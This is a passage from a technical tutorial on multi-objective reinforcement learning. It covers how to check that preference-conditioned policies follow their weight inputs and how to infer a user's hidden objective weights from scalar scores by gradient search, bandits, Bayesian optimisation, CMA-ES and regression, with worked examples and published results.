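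Some earlier work used cosine similarity, which measures the angle between the weights and the returns. It doesn't show the direction of a mismatch, and it can penalise a correct choice. At w = 0.7, A is the best policy, but cosine similarity scores B higher because B's return of (7, 6) makes a smaller angle with the weights (0.7, 0.3).

De las Heras Molins and colleagues tested these measures on three games: Tetris, a version of Snake with many competing snakes, and MOBA, in which two teams of five fight to destroy each other's base. They compared the preference-conditioned version of PPO described earlier with two baselines that can't respond to weights. One is ordinary PPO with a single reward. The other trains under varying weights but never receives them as input, so it learns one compromise for all of them. For each method and game, they trained 30 agents, selected the best, and ran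 it with 30 evenly spaced weight vectors.

| Game | Hypervolume (PPO / unconditioned / conditioned) | Expected utility (same order) | Rank correlations, conditioned agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOBA | 1.330 / 0.345 / 0.365 | 2.31 / 1.65 / 1.69 | avoiding death 0.520, experience 0.737, towers 0.056 |
| Snake | 1.168 / 0.310 / 1.021 | 1.99 / 1.76 / 1.97 | food −0.160, corpses −0.655, avoiding death 0.959 |
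| Tetris | 0.127 / 0.118 / 0.428 | 5.68 / 5.71 / 5.82 | combos 0.874, fast drops 0.733, rotations 0.695 |

Hypervolume and expected utility are not reliable tests of steering, because ordinary PPO scores highest on both in two of the three games even though it can't be steered. Cosine similarity is no more reliable, since PPO and the conditioned agent tie at 0.783 in Snake. Sparsity does separate the conditioned agent from the others in every game, but only because the conditioned agent's value is the worst. In Tetris, for example, its sparsity is 0.0234, compared with 0.0001 for PPO.

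The rank correlations show which objectives the weights control. With 30 weight vectors, chance often produces a correlation of up to about 0.36 in either direction, so the results show no clear sign of control over towers in MOBA or food in Snake. The weight on eating corpses has the opposite of its intended effect, and de las Heras Molins and colleagues suspect the reward design is the cause. Eating a corpse gives a reward of 0.01, while food gives 0.1 and a collision gives -1, so the corpse reward has little influence unless its weight is very high.

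The unconditioned baseline shows how much returns vary by chance alone. In Tetris, its returns stay in a narrow band, while the conditioned agent's returns rise with the weights. De las Heras Molins and colleagues omit ρ when an agent's returns are nearly constant, because it is then undefined. These correlations all come from one selected agent per method and game, so they don't measure how much controllability varies between training runs.

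### Why a perfect policy doesn't score 1

The rank correlation ρ reaches 1 only if returns keep rising with the weights. With linear weights, the best returns are flat inside each optimality region and jump at the borders. On the grid from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, the perfect agent plays C four times, B three times and A four times, with returns of 0, 7 and 10 on the first objective. These ties reduce its ρ to 0.94. If noise breaks the ties at random, its average ρ falls to 0.89. The blending agent has a ρ of 1, even though it delivers less utility.

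De las Heras Molins and colleagues recommend Kendall's rank correlation if returns should only rise with the weights, and Spearman's if they should also be roughly proportional. Linear weights guarantee only that returns rise, so Kendall's fits them better. Ties still affect it, though, and the perfect agent scores 0.85 on the usual tie-adjusted version.

The units of the rewards matter even more. If we record the second objective in units a hundred times smaller, as in the earlier example, C is the best policy at every grid point except w = 1. The perfect agent's ρ then falls to 0.5, although it still behaves optimally at every weight. A correlation of 0.52, like the one for avoiding death in MOBA, could therefore come from an agent that responds poorly to the weight input or from a good agent for which the same policy is best over a wide range of weights.

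With three or more objectives, even a perfect agent's return on an objective can fall as its weight rises, because the other weights change too. Suppose policy X returns (10, 0, 5) and policy Y returns (0, 10, 2). At weights (0.7, 0, 0.3), X has the higher weighted return, 8.5 to 0.6. At (0, 0.6, 0.4), Y does, 6.8 to 2. The agent's return on the third objective therefore falls from 5 to 2 as its weight rises from 0.3 to 0.4.

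We can avoid this by raising one weight at a time and keeping the others in fixed proportion to each other. The problem then effectively has two objectives, the chosen one and a fixed mixture of the rest, and a perfect agent's return on the chosen objective never falls as its weight rises. If a real agent's return falls by more than the noise, its policy is suboptimal for at least some of the weights tested.

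*GraphAllocBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also varies the weight on each objective in turn. In its problems, an agent allocates a city's resources. Its ordering score is Spearman's correlation, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and averaged over objectives. On one problem with 100 kinds of resource and 100 demands, a network designed for graphs found better outcomes than an ordinary network but followed the weights less closely. The hypervolume rose from 3.6 to 14.2 million, while the ordering score fell from 0.86 to 0.67. Ties are a less likely explanation for the lower score here than in the three-policy example, because the agents trained with a smooth Tchebycheff utility, under which returns should change more gradually.

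### Two checks from the 2019 experiments

Yang and colleagues had already plotted the dialogue assistant's success rate against the weight on success, averaging about 500 dialogues per point. The success rate rises with the weight for both the envelope and the scalarised networks, but stays flat for the unconditioned baseline, agents trained with a single fixed weighting. The envelope network has the highest success rate when the weight on success is above 0.5.

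The agents with fixed weightings show another way in which weights can fail to steer behaviour:

| Weight on success during training | Success rate | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 87.6% | 7.4 |
| 0.5 | 88.2% | 8.9 |
| 0.8 | 85.3% | 9.4 |

Dialogues get longer as the weight on brevity falls, as intended, but the agent with the highest weight on success succeeds least often. This agent has no weight input, so the result can't come from ignoring one. Yang and colleagues suggest that success alone is hard to learn from because that reward comes only at the end of a dialogue. A flat or falling curve can therefore mean that the agent hasn't learned the task well enough under some weights.

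The paper's second check compares the network's predictions with its behaviour, using two scores of the form 1/(1 + α × error). The executed score uses the adaptation error, and the predicted score uses the same error calculated from the network's own estimates. In Deep Sea Treasure, the envelope network's executed score is 0.998, compared with the predicted score of 0.850 given earlier. In the depth-7 fruit tree, with 128 sampled weights, the executed score is 0.814 and the predicted score is 0.759, which correspond to errors of 2.3% and 3.2%. The scores for the two tasks aren't comparable, because α is 0.01 in Deep Sea Treasure and 10 in the fruit tree.

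The envelope agent performs better than it predicts in both tasks. The scalarised network performs worse than it predicts in the same fruit tree, with an executed score of 0.631 and a predicted score of 0.692. Its predicted utility is closer to the best possible utility than the utility it achieves, so it must overestimate its returns on average. A check of the weight input should therefore use returns from actual episodes, not the network's estimates.

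### A sweep to run before the search

A simple sweep over the weights gives more information than any of these scores.

1. Choose a grid of weights. Two objectives with steps of 0.05 need 21 points. Six objectives need 252 points with steps of 0.2, and 3,003 with steps of 0.1.
2. Run the policy for several episodes at each point, without exploratory random actions. Record the average vector return and its standard error.
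3. Group returns that differ by no more than the noise. Each group is one distinct behaviour.
4. Map which inputs produce each behaviour. Add points near the borders, since Yang and colleagues found small mismatches between weights and policies where the best policy changes.
5. Score every recorded return under every weight on the grid. Flag a weight if the return from another input scores higher there than its own. Confirm the difference with fresh episodes, because the highest of many noisy averages tends to be too high.

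The initial comparison in step 5 needs no new episodes because the vector returns are already available. Suppose an agent switches from B to A at w = 0.75 instead of 2/3, and the sweep uses a grid with steps of 0.1. At w = 0.7 the agent plays B, for a utility of 6.7. At w = 0.8 it plays A, whose returns would give a utility of 7 at w = 0.7. The sweep therefore flags w = 0.7, with a loss of 0.3.

Jiang and colleagues use a related check, the share of a policy's returns that are not dominated by any of its others. On three problems with five objectives, one method with high hypervolume had shares of only 0.09 to 0.22, so most of its inputs gave outcomes that were clearly worse than others it could produce. But this check can miss a mismatch between weights and behaviour. The reversed agent passes with a share of 1 because none of its returns dominates another, but step 5 flags eight of its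 11 inputs.

The search can still find the right behaviour when a weight is flagged. If the hidden weight is 0.9, a search over the reversed agent's inputs will settle below 1/3, where the agent plays A. That is the right policy, but the input is a very poor estimate of the weight. The list from step 3 can also supply candidates for the search.

The sweep can't reveal a behaviour that the agent never learned. If the agent has learned only A and C, and switches between them at w = 0.5, the sweep flags no weights. One way to look for missing behaviours is to train an ordinary single-objective agent at a few weights, starting where the conditioned policy switches between two very different returns. At w = 0.5, such an agent could find B, which scores 6.5 there, compared with 5 for A or C. If it does, the conditioned policy needs more training.

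## Searching the weight input with scalar returns

Once a sweep has shown that the weight input works, the agent can take on a new task with hidden weights, where each episode gives it a single score. Yang and colleagues keep the network fixed and search for the best weight input. The search has only m − 1 numbers to find, so it should need far fewer episodes than training did.

### The search objective

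The search adjusts a probability distribution over weight vectors instead of a single vector. The distribution is a Gaussian with means μ₁, …, μₘ, which are non-negative and sum to one, and the same fixed standard deviation σ for every objective. Truncation keeps every draw on the weight simplex. The search looks for the means that maximise

J(μ) = E_ω[ E_τ[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ] ]

The outer average is over weights ω drawn from the Gaussian, and the inner average is over the episodes τ that the fixed policy produces when given ω. Each rₜ is a scalar reward from the new task, so the hidden weights ω* affect J only through these rewards.

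A plain version of the procedure runs as follows.

1. Choose starting means, such as equal weights, and a value for σ.
2. Draw a weight vector ω from the Gaussian.
3. Run one episode with ω as the network's input and record the scalar return.
4. After a few draws, move μ towards the weights that scored well. Set any negative means to zero and rescale the means to sum to one.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the episodes run out, then report μ as the inferred weights.

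One episode per draw of ω is enough. The episode's return is a noisy measure of how good ω is, but the noise averages out across draws.

### Why the search has to sample

An ordinary gradient method, which changes the input in the direction that raises the score, fails here because the score is flat within each optimality region and jumps at the borders. In the three-policy example with a hidden weight of w\* = 0.9, policies A, B and C score 9, 6.9 and 1. A well-trained agent scores 1 for inputs below 4/11, 6.9 for inputs from there to 2/3, and 9 above that. At an input of 0.5 the slope is zero, so the method would leave the input unchanged.

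Averaging the score over a Gaussian turns its steps into a smooth curve. With μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.1, about 8.6% of draws fall below 4/11 and 4.8% fall above 2/3. Raising μ slightly moves some draws from C's region to B's and some from B's to A's, so the average score rises. The true slope of J at this point is about 11.4, but the agent can't calculate it without knowing where the borders are and what each policy scores.

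It can estimate the slope from scores alone, using a method called REINFORCE. Let R(w) be the average score with input w, and p(w | μ) the probability density of drawing w. Then

J(μ) = ∫ R(w) p(w | μ) dw

Only p depends on μ, so differentiating J doesn't require differentiating R. Since the derivative of p equals p times the derivative of log p,

dJ/dμ = ∫ R(w) p(w | μ) (d log p / dμ) dw = E[ R(w) × d log p / dμ ]

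For a Gaussian without truncation, log p is −(w − μ)²/(2σ²) plus a constant, and its derivative is (w − μ)/σ². This gives

dJ/dμ = E[ R(w)(w − μ)/σ² ]

Each draw moves μ towards itself in proportion to its score. With more objectives, the formula is the same, except that the vector ω replaces w and μ becomes a vector.

A common way to code the rule is to multiply the log-probability of each draw by minus its score and let the software differentiate the result. PyTorch's *Probability distributions* documentation explains that the minus sign is needed because optimisers minimise and we want to maximise. The method requires a density that is differentiable in its parameters, as a Gaussian is, but the staircase can have any shape.

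### Subtracting a baseline

The raw estimate is very noisy when all scores are positive, because every draw then pulls μ towards itself, even one that scored badly. Suppose the agent draws 0.55 and 0.6, and both times plays B and scores 6.9. The equal scores don't show which direction is better, but the formula gives an average of 51.75, a strong push upwards. Draws of 0.4 and 0.45 would give an equally strong push downwards.

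The remedy is to subtract a baseline b, such as the average score, from each return:

g = average of (Rᵢ − b)(wᵢ − μ)/σ² over the draws

Subtracting a fixed baseline from the scores leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because w − μ averages zero. The update then moves μ toward draws that score above the baseline and away from draws that score below it. In both earlier pairs, each score equals the pair's average, so using that average as the baseline correctly gives an estimate of zero.

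### One step on the three-policy example

Suppose the hidden weight is w\* = 0.9, μ is 0.5 and σ is 0.1. The agent draws the weights 0.7 and 0.45. With 0.7 it plays A and scores 9, and with 0.45 it plays B and scores 6.9. The baseline is the average of the two scores, 7.95.

| Draw | Policy | Score | Score − baseline | (w − μ)/σ² | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | A | 9 | +1.05 | +20 | 21 |
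| 0.45 | B | 6.9 | −1.05 | −5 | 5.25 |

The average of the two products is 13.125, so a step size of 0.004 raises μ by 0.0525 to 0.5525. Both draws raise μ because the update moves it towards the better draw and away from the worse one.

This pair was lucky, because at μ = 0.5 about 76% of pairs fall in a single region, score the same and leave μ unchanged. The average estimate from a pair is about 5.7, half the true slope, because the baseline is computed from the same two draws. With n draws, the average estimate is (n − 1)/n of the true slope. This affects the speed of the search but not its average direction.

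With two objectives and noiseless scores, these settings take about 23 episodes to move μ from 0.5 to 0.7 and about 40 to move it to 0.8, if we ignore chance variation.

### The effect of σ

With a small σ, the search can't detect distant borders. At σ = 0.02 and μ = 0.5, the nearest border is almost seven standard deviations away, so the policy plays B on practically every draw and the search stalls. A large σ lets the search detect the borders but also spreads draws across them. At σ = 0.3, about 27% of draws fall outside A's region even with the best possible mean, μ = 1.

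The choice is harder when the objectives have very different scales. In the version of the example with smaller units for the second objective, B is best only for weights from 0.983 to 0.995. If the hidden weight is 0.99, B scores 12.93, C scores 10 and A scores 9.9. When the search starts at μ = 0.5 with σ = 0.1, each draw has less than a one-in-a-million chance of being an input at which the agent plays B. A and C score almost the same, so their returns also give the search little indication of which way to move.

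The blurring also affects where the search ends, because J is the average score over all the draws, not the score at μ. In the original units with σ = 0.1, J is highest at μ = 0.515, the middle of B's region, when the hidden weight is 0.5. When the hidden weight is 0.6, a draw in C's region scores 2.6 less than one in B's, while a draw in A's region scores only 0.6 less, so the best mean moves away from C to 0.564. When the hidden weight is 0.9, J keeps rising until μ reaches 1. A search that finds the maximum of J can therefore return a mean that differs from the hidden weight.

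### Truncation near the corners

Truncation changes the gradient term (w − μ)/σ² to (w − w̄)/σ², where w̄ is the mean of the truncated distribution. The values of w̄ and μ are almost equal when μ is near the middle of the interval, but they differ when μ is near either end.

Suppose μ has reached 0.95, still with σ = 0.1. Draws can't exceed 1, so they average about 0.90. Nearly all of them make the policy play A, which scores 9, so moving μ would gain almost nothing. Yet without a baseline, the uncorrected formula gives an average gradient of about −46, which would push μ down to 0.77 with a step size of 0.004. Using the average score of the same draws as the baseline removes this problem too, because the estimate then depends only on whether higher weights went with higher scores within the batch.

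This matters for the published tests, because all their targets are at corners of the simplex.

### Related methods

Parameter-exploring policy gradients work the same way. They draw a controller's parameters from a Gaussian at the start of an episode, keep them for the whole episode, and use the score to update the Gaussian. They usually update σ as well as μ, so the search can start wide and then narrow, which would make σ easier to choose here. Evolution strategies, which are closely related, try many perturbed copies of a parameter vector and move it towards the copies that score best.

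Researchers often use these methods to train neural networks with thousands or millions of parameters. Here the network is already trained and the search adjusts at most five numbers, so each score gives much more information about which way to change them.

### Details missing from the paper

Yang and colleagues describe their method as "a combination of policy gradient (e.g., REINFORCE) and stochastic search". They don't explain how the two parts fit together, or give σ, the step size, the starting means, the number of draws per update or any baseline. "Stochastic search" may refer only to the random draws that are already part of REINFORCE, or to a separate step, such as trying random weights and keeping the best.

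The term "truncated Gaussian" is also ambiguous with more than two objectives. It could mean a Gaussian restricted to the simplex, or the recipe for the training weights, which rescales positive Gaussian draws to sum to one. These give different distributions. With the second, the gradient formula applies to the draws before rescaling, and the rescaling becomes part of the unknown function that turns a draw into a score.

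The released code is in Yang's *Deep Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* repository. Its README has example commands for training on the fruit tree, the dialogue task and Mario, but none for the search, so anyone repeating the search would have to look for its settings in the source files. The paper's other settings can't be relied on to match the code, since the README's fruit-tree example uses batches of 256 transitions and the paper gives 32.

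The published results suggest how the search keeps its means valid. In the fruit tree, 19 of the 30 inferred weights that should be zero are exactly zero. Gradient steps would almost never produce an exact zero, so the code probably sets negative means to zero. In one Mario variant, three of the five weights are 0.0211, which suggests that the code enforces a small positive minimum and then rescales the weights.

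A NeurIPS reviewer of Yang and colleagues' paper called weight recovery its "least well-studied contribution". The reviewer doubted that a Gaussian was the right assumption and suggested Bayesian optimisation, which uses a statistical model of earlier trials to choose each new one.

### Results on the fruit tree

Yang and colleagues tested the search on six tasks in the fruit tree of depth 6. In each task, the hidden weight was 1 for one nutrient and 0 for the others, so the score was the amount of that nutrient in the fruit. The search used 15 episodes per task, or 0.3% of the 5,000 episodes used to train the network. The table gives the inferred weights, with the weight on the correct nutrient in bold.

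| Hidden target | Protein | Carbs | Fats | Vitamins | Minerals | Water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein | **0.96** | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Carbs | 0 | **0.91** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Fats | 0.05 | 0 | **0.95** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vitamins | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0 | **0.75** | 0.07 | 0 |
| Minerals | 0 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 | **0.75** | 0.16 |
| Water | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0.95** |

The search puts the largest weight on the correct nutrient in all six tasks, and that weight averages 0.88. Random guessing would get all six right once in 46,656 attempts, so the search clearly extracts information from the scores.

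The search is also fast. If it started from equal weights, the weight on the target rose from 0.17 to 0.88 in 15 episodes, about 0.05 per episode. The worked example above moves about half as fast, even with its lucky pair, so Yang and colleagues probably took larger steps, used a wider Gaussian or relied on the stochastic search for much of the progress.

This speed is possible because the fruit tree has no randomness. A given weight input always leads to the same fruit, so one episode is enough to measure its score exactly.

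### Results on Super Mario Bros.

The Mario test had five variants, each rewarding one of the five objectives. The search ran for 100 episodes per variant, again about 0.3% of the number used in training. Yang and colleagues point out that 100 episodes are far too few to train a single-objective agent for a new variant, even one pre-trained on other tasks. Their network needed about 5,000 episodes before its performance levelled off.

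These are the weights inferred with the envelope agent:

| Hidden target | Forward | Time | Staying alive | Coins | Enemies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | **0.53** | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Time | 0.20 | **0.22** | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Staying alive | 0.22 | 0.13 | **0.35** | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Coins | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.02 | **0.70** | 0.02 |
| Enemies | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.39 | **0.23** |

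Yang and colleagues describe the inferred weights in both domains as "concentrated on the diagonal", which is accurate for the fruit tree but somewhat overstated for Mario. In Mario, the largest weight is on the correct objective in three of the five variants. In the time variant, the search gives more weight to staying alive, and in the enemies variant it gives far more to coins. The correct objective comes second in both. Random guessing would get at least three of five right about 6% of the time, so the count alone is only moderate evidence that the search works in Mario.

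In the time variant, the return seems to have barely changed as the search varied the weights. All five weights are within 0.06 of 0.2, so if the search started from equal weights, it had barely moved after 100 episodes. The time penalty is small, and its total may differ too little between the agent's behaviours to stand out from the noise. In the enemies variant, the search did move, but towards coins. This may be because an agent looking for coins also meets and eliminates more enemies, so the coin setting would score well. The paper doesn't test either explanation.

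The same search with the scalarised agent did much worse:

| Hidden target | Weight on target, envelope | Weight on target, scalarised | Largest weight, scalarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 0.53 | 0.23 | Staying alive, 0.34 |
| Time | 0.22 | 0.14 | Staying alive, 0.28 |
| Staying alive | 0.35 | 0.09 | Coins, 0.38 |
| Coins | 0.70 | 0.12 | Staying alive, 0.35 |
| Enemies | 0.23 | 0.07 | Coins, 0.34 |

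The scalarised agent's largest weight is never on the correct objective, and in three variants the correct objective gets the smallest of the five weights. On average it gets 0.13, compared with 0.41 for the envelope agent. Giving every objective a weight of 0.2 without any search would have been closer than the scalarised agent's result. A likely cause is that the weight input doesn't control the scalarised agent's behaviour properly, which the sweep described earlier could have revealed. Chance could also explain part of the difference, since three successes placed at random among the ten searches would all belong to the envelope agent about 8% of the time.

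### Limits of the evidence

The tables of inferred weights give no error bars or number of runs for either set of results, whereas the main comparison used five training runs. Each row may therefore come from a single search. Because the method draws weights at random, repeating the search could give a noticeably different answer, especially in Mario.

Yang and colleagues also report only the inferred weights, not the scores the agent reached with them, so it is unclear whether the errors lowered those scores. An agent that infers 0.75 for vitamins may still pick the fruit with the most vitamins, or it may pick a worse one. The inferred weights in the two Mario misses could likewise still produce good play.

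Every target put all the weight on one objective, so no test used mixed weights such as 0.6 and 0.4, even though mixed weights are the reason for training over the whole simplex. Single-objective targets also make the method look better, since any move towards the right corner reduces the error. The paper doesn't compare the method with another way of searching. In the fruit tree, trying each of the six corners once would take six episodes and show which scored best.

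### The original game score

In another test, the trained Mario agent received only the game score as its reward. After 100 episodes, the inferred weights were 0.3725 for moving forward and 0.2307 for time, leaving about 0.40 for the other three objectives combined. Yang and colleagues consider this consistent with how people play, because completing the stage earns a large bonus, so players' first priority is to reach the flag before time runs out.

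The test that uses the game's own score is closer to practical use than the other tests, because that score was not built from the agent's five objectives. For the same reason, there are no true weights to compare with the inferred ones. The game gives points for coins and enemies but not for moving right, although a player has to move right to reach the flag. The inferred weights therefore describe which behaviour earned a high score, not how the game calculates it.

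### Searching with noisy scores

The dialogue assistant was the motivating case for hidden weights, but Yang and colleagues didn't test the search on it. Noise would make the search much harder there than on the fruit tree. In the invented example from the start, the brisk style is worth 4.5 to the driver and the thorough style 4. A success adds 10 points at the driver's weights, so even if the number of turns never changes, the score of one dialogue has a standard deviation of about 4.8 for the brisk style and 3 for the thorough one. The agent would need about 500 dialogues in each style for the gap of 0.5 to reach two standard errors.

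The weather request is easier because the gap is 1.7 points, but it would still take about 86 dialogues in each style. No user would sit through that many, so the assistant would have to pool scores from many users who share the same weights or get more information from each dialogue.

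## Faster estimators: candidate lists, Bayesian optimisation and regression

The truncated-Gaussian search uses many episodes on inputs that produce the same behaviour, and it discards each score after updating the mean. Other estimators extract more information from each score, but they have extra requirements, such as a list of the policy's behaviours, a smooth score or a separate measurement of each objective.

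### Trying a list of behaviours

If the sweep found only a few distinct behaviours, the agent can try each one on the new task and keep the best. In the three-policy example with a hidden weight of 0.5, three noiseless episodes are enough to identify B as the best, which narrows the hidden weight to the region where B is optimal.

If the scores are noisy, the agent has to repeat some trials. This is a multi-armed bandit problem, the standard model of choosing repeatedly among options ("arms") with unknown average payoffs. One common rule is to pick the arm with the highest value of

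average score so far + c√(ln t / n),

where t is the total number of episodes so far, n is the number of times the agent has tried this arm, and c controls how much it explores. A behaviour therefore gets another trial if it has scored well or if the agent has rarely tried it.

A bandit method needs each behaviour's average score to stay the same and the list to contain a good option, but it assumes nothing about how the weights affect the score. However, it must try every arm at least once. Covering the 64 leaves of the depth-6 fruit tree would take 64 episodes, whereas Yang and colleagues used 15. The basic method also treats the arms as unrelated, so a low score for one protein-rich fruit doesn't steer the agent away from other protein-rich fruits.

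### Learning from similar behaviours

In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) used a much longer list of candidates. Their six-legged robot had to find a new way to walk after damage, such as the loss of a leg. Before the damage, they classified gaits by the share of time each leg spent on the ground, then searched in simulation for the fastest gait of each type. The search ran 40 million trials, which took about two weeks on one computer, and produced a map of about 13,000 gaits with a predicted speed for each.

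The damaged robot chose from this map by Bayesian optimisation. It modelled gait speeds with a Gaussian process, which gives an expected speed and an uncertainty for every gait and assumes that similar gaits have similar speeds. The robot tried a gait with a high expected speed or high uncertainty, measured its speed and updated the predictions for similar gaits. It stopped when a measured speed exceeded 90% of the best speed still predicted for any gait.

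The damaged robot needed a median of eight trials, or about a minute. With one leg missing it reached 0.21 metres per second, compared with 0.04 for a standard hand-designed gait under the same damage. Cully and colleagues then used a simulator to test which parts of the method mattered. They removed each leg in turn and ran every variant 480 times. The table gives median speeds in metres per second.

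| Search method | After 17 trials | After 150 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Map, Bayesian optimisation, predicted speeds | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Map, random choice | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Map, Bayesian optimisation without predicted speeds | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Map, policy gradient | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| No map, Bayesian optimisation over 36 gait parameters | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| No map, policy gradient over 36 gait parameters | 0.02 | 0.06 |

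Most of the benefit came from having a list of good behaviours. Policy gradient did badly at first because it needed 15 trials to estimate each gradient, so it made only one update in 17 trials. Bayesian optimisation without the predicted speeds did no better than random choice, because 17 trials are too few to learn how performance varies across a six-dimensional space. The fruit tree task has five free weights and Yang and colleagues used 15 episodes, so a Gaussian process that starts with no information might do badly for the same reason.

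Because the weights are hidden, the agent can't predict a single score for each behaviour in advance. But if it knows each behaviour's vector return, it can predict every behaviour's score under any guess about the weights. Regression, described below, uses this directly.

A map can't help if it contains no suitable behaviour. Cully and colleagues also tested a robotic arm under 14 kinds of damage. In two of these, the arm reached its target in only 60% and 80% of runs, because the map didn't contain the movements the arm needed.

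### Bayesian optimisation over the weights

An agent without a candidate list can apply Bayesian optimisation to the weight input. One reviewer of Yang and colleagues' paper suggested this instead of their search, in the published reviews (NeurIPS, 2019).

Suppose the agent has tried some inputs and received scores **R**. A Gaussian process with prior mean m predicts the score at a new input w as follows:

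expected score = m + **k**ᵀK⁻¹(**R** − m)

variance = k(w, w) − **k**ᵀK⁻¹**k**

The function k(w, w′) specifies how strongly the scores at inputs w and w′ should be related. The matrix K contains the function's values for every pair of tried inputs, and the vector **k** contains its values for w paired with each tried input.

In the three-policy example with a hidden weight of 0.9, suppose the agent has tried 0.2, where it plays C and scores 1, and 0.5, where it plays B and scores 6.9. Let the prior mean be 5, the prior standard deviation 3, and k(w, w′) = 9 exp(−(w − w′)²/0.08), so that the correlation between scores at two inputs fades over a few tenths. The predicted score is then 6.9 at an input of 0.7, with a standard deviation of 2.3, and 7.5 at 0.6, with a standard deviation of 1.3. If the agent picks the input with the highest sum of predicted score and standard deviation, it tries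 about 0.7 next. There it plays A and scores 9, the best possible result, on its third episode. The gradient search would take about 23 episodes to move its mean from 0.5 to 0.7.

This example makes the method look better than it is, because the chosen settings suit the problem. A Gaussian process of this kind assumes a smooth curve, but the true score is flat within each region and jumps at the borders. It can therefore miss a narrow region, such as B's when the second objective is in smaller units, because the scores on either side don't indicate the score inside. Rescaling the objectives before training widens such regions. Another option is to find the behaviour with the sweep beforehand and add it to the candidate list.

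### CMA-ES and policies conditioned on physics

Yu, Liu and Turk (2018), in *Policy Transfer with Strategy Optimization*, similarly searched over a conditioned policy's input, but their input described the physics of the environment. They trained each policy in a simulator while varying properties such as friction and body mass, and gave the policy those values as input. When the physics changed, they kept the network fixed and searched for the input that gave the highest return in the new environment.

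They used CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy). Like other evolution strategies, it moves towards the candidates that score best. It also adjusts the width and shape of the Gaussian it draws them from, so the search can spread out in directions that improve the score.

With five inputs, their version draws eight candidates per round and averages three episodes for each, so a round takes 24 episodes. Their budget of 50,000 steps allowed roughly 100 to 300 episodes. This is far less than the million steps they used to train most of their comparison policies directly in the new environment, but much more than the 15 episodes available in the fruit tree, which would not complete two rounds even with one episode per candidate.

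Yu and colleagues compared their method with three others, which they kept training in the new environment for the same number of steps. Their method was the only one that worked in every example, although on some robots another did equally well. When they moved a one-legged hopper to a different physics simulator, a policy with two physical inputs failed, while policies with five or ten succeeded. They suggest that varying only two properties during training produced too few different behaviours to choose from. On the hopper and a four-legged robot, Bayesian optimisation performed about as well as CMA-ES, but its results were noisier and it took more computation.

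Some of the new environments differed in ways that no input could represent, such as a delay in the robot's signals or a soft foot. The search still found good behaviour because it used only the return, so the best input didn't have to describe the real physics. The same applies to a search over objective weights when users care about something outside the trained objectives, such as politeness on the restaurant hotline.

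### Searching the input of a pretrained behaviour model

A behavioural foundation model is a policy trained on recorded movements without rewards. Its extra input, z, is a list of numbers that selects a behaviour. Although z resembles a weight vector, it typically has 50 to a few hundred entries, and they have no names such as "speed" or "safety".

Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*, tested how far a search over z could improve such a model on a given task. They first calculated a starting value by regression, then searched around it with the network fixed. Their method LoLA draws values of z from a Gaussian with a fixed spread and moves the mean by policy gradient, much as Yang and colleagues do with weights. It compares each draw's score with the average of the other draws' scores:

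g = average of (Rᵢ − average of the other scores)(zᵢ − μ)/σ²

Leaving each draw's own score out of the batch average corrects the shrinkage that an ordinary batch average causes. In the earlier example with draws of 0.7 and 0.45, this doubles the estimate from 13.125 to 26.25. Averaged over many pairs, the corrected estimate gives the true slope instead of half of it.

LoLA also starts several trials from the same state, so that differences in score come from z rather than the starting point. This requires an environment that can return to any earlier state, which is easy in a simulator but usually impossible with a user or a real robot.

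Sikchi and colleagues tested their methods on four models and 64 tasks. In 20 episodes, LoLA improved on the regression starting point by about 10% on simpler simulated bodies and about 40% on a humanoid. When they started from a random z instead, performance began lower and took much longer to catch up, if it did at all. Their other method, ReLA, trains a small extra network to correct the model's estimates of future reward. On the simpler bodies, it eventually matched LoLA's performance but arrived at different values of z. A good score therefore does not identify a single z, just as it cannot distinguish between weights within one optimality region.

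Later work has applied similar searches to humanoid robots. *BFM-Zero* (2025) used the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly draws candidates and fits a new Gaussian to the best of them. A real robot with a 4 kg weight attached to its torso lost its balance on one leg and hit something within five seconds, but balanced for more than 15 seconds with the improved z. For a leaping motion, the search drew 2,048 samples in each of six rounds. *Latent Jacobian Steer* (2026) simulates 1,024 candidates for each decision and allows up to 30 decisions per task. Testing this many candidates is realistic only in a simulator, so these methods are suitable for inferring hidden weights only if a computer can produce the scores.

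A pretrained model can also supply the list of behaviours. In *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity*, Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026) search over the inputs to a fixed model to find the best behaviour of each type, and store the results in a grid of 2,500 cells. On difficult tasks with rare rewards, such as moving a cube with a robot arm, their method found large repertoires, while methods that searched directly over network parameters almost completely failed. Each run takes 200,000 simulated episodes, but can be done before the new task arrives. Bendib and colleagues mention recovery from damage as one use for the repertoire.

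### Solving for the weights

All the methods so far treat the score as the output of an unknown function. But the setting assumes that the score is a weighted sum, so if the agent knows a policy's vector return, each score gives a linear equation in the hidden weights.

In the three-policy example, suppose A scores 5 and B scores 6.5. Then

10ω₁ = 5

7ω₁ + 6ω₂ = 6.5

The first equation gives ω₁ = 0.5, and substituting this into the second gives ω₂ = 0.5. Two noiseless episodes are enough to find the weights exactly, whereas comparing the scores of all three behaviours gave only a range. If the agent also uses the constraint that the weights sum to one, it needs only A's score.

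With more episodes than weights, the agent can use least squares. If the rows of V are the vector returns and **u** contains the scores, the estimate is

ω̂ = (VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ**u**.

The matrix VᵀV is invertible only if the returns include m linearly independent vectors, where m is the number of objectives. Repeating one policy in a deterministic environment adds no new equation.

The fruit tree is an ideal case because it is deterministic. Yang and colleagues assigned the nutrients at random, so six different fruits almost certainly give independent equations. An agent that knew the fruits from its sweep could find all six weights exactly in six episodes, whereas the gradient search gave only approximate weights after 15.

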